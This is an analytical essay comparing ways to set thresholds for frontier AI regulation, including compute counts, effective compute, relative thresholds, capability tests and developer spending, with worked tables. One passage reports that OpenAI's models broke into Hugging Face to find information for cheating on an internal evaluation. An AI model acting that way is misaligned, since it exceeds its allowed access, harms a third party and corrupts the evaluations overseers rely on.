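Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can change the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object, and can extend that period to six. The Commission has obtained an outside study, *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (2025). California's Department of Technology can only advise, so changing the state's threshold requires a new law. Anthropic's framework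 would have a federal agency review the criteria for covered developers at least once a year.

Under SB 53, the department should also look for a definition that is simple, that outsiders can verify, and that lets developers tell before training whether it applies to them. A plain operation count does well on all three criteria, so the state will probably change the threshold's value before it changes what the threshold measures.

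In its comments on a draft report to California, the legal research institute LawAI recommended that legislators keep thresholds up to date by stating the law's purpose, scheduling periodic reviews, and assigning updates to a body with the necessary information and expertise. That purpose determines whether the threshold should rise or fall as methods improve.

For a fixed danger, the most useful evidence is a list of recent models with their compute totals and their results on tests of dangerous capabilities. If the smallest compute total among models that pass a test is 4 × 10^25 operations, a threshold of 10^26 is too high for that danger. This comparison reflects every kind of efficiency gain at the relevant scale, and the reviewer doesn't have to estimate f(C). It requires developers to disclose their totals, at least confidentially, and to all count the compute used for synthetic data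 and reinforcement learning in the same way.

Such a list shows only what has already happened. To forecast the next year, a reviewer needs matched runs of old and new methods at several amounts of compute, as close to the threshold as possible. If the new method is about 5 times as efficient at 10^24 operations, the old method needs about 5 × 10^24 to match it. On the cost assumptions above, that run alone would cost $6 million to $28 million in chip time, before any tuning. A national government could afford this, but a state technology department probably couldn't. Large developers may already have some of these results from planning their own runs, so requiring them to share the results would be cheaper.

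If efficiency improves 2.7-fold a year, even a threshold set correctly in January is 2.7 times too high by the following January, and the error keeps growing until a revision is adopted. A reviewer could allow for this by setting the threshold low at the start, but no single threshold can account for the differences between models trained in the same year, such as the sevenfold difference that overtraining alone produced in the earlier example.

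Few people oppose updating thresholds in principle, but proposals often don't specify how to do it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's June 2026 federal plan gives much more detail on how federal law would override state law than on how to define or measure a threshold. Anthropic argued in an earlier proposal, *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, that any framework must be "designed for evolution". Yet Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, criticises the company's draft bill as rigid because the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. With state laws overridden, only Congress could strengthen those rules.

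### Counting effective compute

A regulator could instead keep the threshold fixed and adjust how it counts a model's training compute. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gains since a reference method, so as methods improve, a threshold of 10^26 effective operations would still correspond to roughly the same level of capability. In principle, this works whether the gains stay level, grow or fade.

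AI companies have used effective compute to decide when to test their own models. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required new tests of dangerous capabilities after each fourfold increase in effective compute. It suggested tracking this increase with measures such as loss on a test set. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for new tests whenever effective compute had more than doubled. When Anthropic revised its policy in October 2024, it kept the fourfold trigger and added a second one for six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements. The second trigger covered improvements that don't show up in pre-training loss.

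A company can use a rough estimate because an error usually means, at worst, that it tests a model slightly too early or too late, but a legal threshold requires a figure that an outsider can check. That is difficult when the efficiency gain, f(C), varies with compute. For mixture-of-experts models that activate 10% of their experts, the Ling formula gives a gain of 2.9 at 10^20 operations and 6.6 at 10^25. A developer with a run of 10^25 operations could therefore report 2.9 × 10^25 effective operations based on its small experiments, or 6.6 × 10^25 based on an extrapolated curve. An auditor could determine which figure was right only by training a dense model for comparison, which would be very expensive.

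The choice of reference causes another problem. A 2017 transformer and an LSTM give very different effective totals for the same model, and a legislature could deal with that by naming one of them in the law. But the reference also changes the size of an increase from one model to the next. If two reference methods have the same loss floor and scaling exponents b1 and b2, an increase by a factor of x measured against the first equals

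x^(b1/b2)

measured against the second. With the exponents that Gundlach and colleagues fitted, 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, a fourfold increase in transformer terms is an increase of 4^(0.093/0.067), or nearly 7-fold, in LSTM terms. A company could therefore delay its next round of tests simply by choosing a reference with a steeper curve.

California legislators tried a version of this idea. According to *Thoughts on SB 1047*, an early version of the vetoed bill also covered models expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations, to allow for algorithmic improvements. This wording removes the need to calculate f directly, but somebody still has to decide how well such a model would have performed, and no public model of that kind existed when the legislature was debating the bill.

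Company policies now rely more on capability. OpenAI's April 2025 revision calls for an assessment of every frontier model it plans to release, and of any agent that substantially advances what its models can do. In August 2026, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks, and it paused some internal work on the model (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Anthropic rebuilt its policy in February 2026 around regular risk reports, and Anthropic's framework would apply a similar system to all covered developers. They would have to publish a risk report at least every six months. They would also need a new system card (a document describing a model's tests and abilities) whenever a widely released model is "materially more capable" than earlier ones in a risk area.

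### Following the largest run

A relative threshold covers every model whose training compute is within a set factor, such as ten, of the largest training run so far. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models this rule and two fixed thresholds would each cover.

| Rule | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Above 10^25 operations | 103 to 306 models in total by the end of 2028 |
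| Above 10^26 operations | 45 to 148 models in total by the end of 2028 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run to date | 14 to 16 new models a year, from 2025 to 2028 |

The number of new models that exceed the fixed thresholds also rises every year, so a regulator with a fixed staff would find the relative rule much easier to work with. CSIS counted only about eighteen known models above 10^25 FLOP in May 2026. That number would have to rise steeply for the fixed-threshold forecasts to come true, although many developers keep their compute totals secret.

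A relative threshold suits a law aimed at the most advanced models, because nobody has to measure efficiency gains that help every developer equally. The EU AI Act already defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, so a relative threshold would fit its wording fairly well. But when efficiency gains change with scale, a tenfold difference in compute doesn't always mean the same gap in capability.

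A threshold set relative to the largest training run rises as runs grow, but to cover a fixed danger it would need to fall as training becomes more efficient. Suppose the largest run grows fourfold a year while the compute needed for a given capability falls 2.7-fold. If a model only just meets the threshold this year, a developer could match its abilities next year with about an eleventh of the compute that the threshold then requires (4 × 2.7 ≈ 11). The new model would fall outside the law despite being just as dangerous.

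Developers would also have trouble knowing whether the law applied to them, because the threshold would depend on a rival's secret compute total. The threshold would be 10^26 operations if the largest run used 10^27, the figure Sacks gives for leading models, but 3 × 10^25 if it used 3 × 10^26. A government would have to collect the totals confidentially and publish the threshold every year or so.

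### Testing capabilities

A capability threshold applies when a model can do something dangerous, such as carrying out a sophisticated cyberattack without help. It covers every kind of efficiency gain, including those from reasoning training, distillation and longer thinking, because it measures what the model can do rather than the inputs. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* recounts that when Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked whether the law should instead evaluate "the system's actual risks".

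Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which set how much harm is acceptable. A risk threshold might, for example, prohibit a model from raising the chance of a certain amount of criminal damage by more than some number of percentage points. They consider risk thresholds better in principle but much harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then base most decisions on the capability thresholds. They think regulators should decide how much risk is acceptable in the long run.

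Compute has a separate role in this scheme as the first filter that Heim and Koessler recommend. Without a first filter, every developer would have to run expensive tests to learn whether the law applied to it. That is why *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends compute thresholds as the best available tool for reducing the burden of AI regulation. LawAI also favours using compute as the first filter and capability evaluations as a complement.

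Legislators could set a low compute threshold for a short, cheap set of tests and reserve the heavier duties for models that do well on them. The threshold would still have to be low enough to include those models, since nobody has to test a model that falls below it. A developer might train dozens of models a year above the threshold, so the tests would have to be largely automatic.

Tests can also mislead. In the July 2026 incident, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to look for information that would help them cheat on an internal evaluation. A score obtained that way would have overstated the skill being tested. A test can also understate a model's skill if the testers give it too little time or the wrong tools. The incident also shows that a dangerous model can do harm while it is being tested.

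OpenAI has asked California for changes that would address this last problem. Constantin reports that in August 2026 the company proposed extending SB 53 to frontier models that are still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to watch for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also wants stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. These changes would affect when a developer's duties begin and what it must monitor, but they would leave the 10^26 threshold unchanged, so a dangerous model below it would still not be covered.

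The request, like Anthropic's proposal, drew suspicion about the motives behind it. Darren Kimura, a technology executive, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that competitors might lack the resources to absorb costs that OpenAI can. OpenAI says its new safeguards have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

### Regulating the developer

In a 2025 essay for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed making the company the main subject of regulation. The rules would apply once a developer's yearly spending on AI research and development, or on compute, passed a certain amount. Regulators would then look mostly at how the company manages risk across all its work. Ball and Ramakrishnan would keep some rules for particular models and uses, but give them less weight. Ball has since joined OpenAI.

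This approach avoids several of the counting problems described earlier. A company can't escape coverage by splitting its spending between a teacher model and a student, or by using a lot of compute to find a method that makes the final run smaller. An efficient model at a large company is covered whether its efficiency gains are durable or transient. Auditors already know how to check a company's spending, although the company and the regulator could still disagree about what counts as AI research.

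A high spending threshold can miss efficient small developers. A company that spends $200 million a year could use published methods and a strong teacher model to train a dangerous model without being covered. Fading gains make this more likely because they help smaller training runs most. The threshold works best against dangers that appear first at the largest companies, and it becomes less effective as the methods spread. Over time, inflation and the growth of ordinary AI products also push more companies above the threshold, including some that train no advanced models.

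For that reason, both California's law and Anthropic's framework combine a compute threshold with a test of company size. This exempts small companies and large ones with weak models, but it also exempts any model that either test misses. In California, a rich company whose models all stay below 10^26 operations has no duties as a frontier developer.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, counts which companies to cover among the main decisions California still faces in carrying out SB 53. The law lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose evidence about those practices for government bodies to check. The report argues that early choices will shape how the state manages AI risks for years. It also calls for stronger outside evaluation and better information about serious incidents.

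California's recommendations of November 2026, announced by the Governor, go further. The state, rather than the companies, would set baseline standards for all AI companies. Companies would need independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI systems to design their own successors.

Universal standards would remove the gap below the compute threshold, since a company couldn't escape them by training efficiently. But Sacks's objection would apply much more strongly, because a rule that covers everyone has no size test to protect small firms. The legislature would have to pass these changes, and the burden would depend on how demanding the baseline is and whether the law exempts low-risk systems.

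### One model under each rule

Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations, and legislators want to cover any model at least as capable as one trained with 10^26 operations using 2023 methods. The developer's methods produce a level gain, a growing gain and a small fading gain.

| Gain since 2023 | Measured at 10^22 | Near 3 × 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Growing | 1.25 | 2.3 |
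| Fading | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Combined | 3.0 | 5.1 |

At its real scale, the model is equivalent to one trained with about 1.5 × 10^26 operations using 2023 methods, so the law should cover it. A regulator relying on the small experiments would estimate 9 × 10^25 and conclude that the model falls just below the threshold.

The next table compares two possible owners. One is a large company with $2 billion in AI revenue and a $3 billion research budget. The other is the startup from the earlier example, with $100 million in revenue and a $400 million research budget. Neither has trained a model above 10^26.

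| Rule | Large company | Startup |
|---|---|---|
| California's current threshold, 10^26 | Not covered | Not covered |
| EU threshold, 10^25 | Covered | Covered |
| Anthropic's proposal | Covered | Not covered |
| Threshold revised to 2.0 × 10^25, using gains near that scale | Covered | Covered |
| Threshold revised to 3.3 × 10^25, using gains from small runs | Not covered | Not covered |
| Within a factor of ten of a largest run of 10^27 | Not covered | Not covered |
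| Capability test | Covered if it passes a dangerous level | Covered if it passes a dangerous level |
| Research spending above $1 billion | Covered | Not covered |
| Baseline standards for all AI companies | Covered | Covered |

An effective-compute threshold of 10^26 gives the same results as the two revised thresholds because it uses the same estimates of the efficiency gain. Both remedies depend on where researchers measure that gain. OpenAI's amendment to SB 53 would not change the first row of the table.

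If the gains had been mostly transient, with a combined gain of 3.0 in small runs but only 1.5 near 3 × 10^25 operations, the model would be equivalent to one trained with 4.5 × 10^25 operations using 2023 methods, less than half the intended level. California's current threshold would correctly exclude it, while the EU's rule and Anthropic's proposal would cover a weaker model than legislators intended. The large company would face some unnecessary testing and reporting. The startup would face this only under the EU's rule, where it could try to rebut the presumption.
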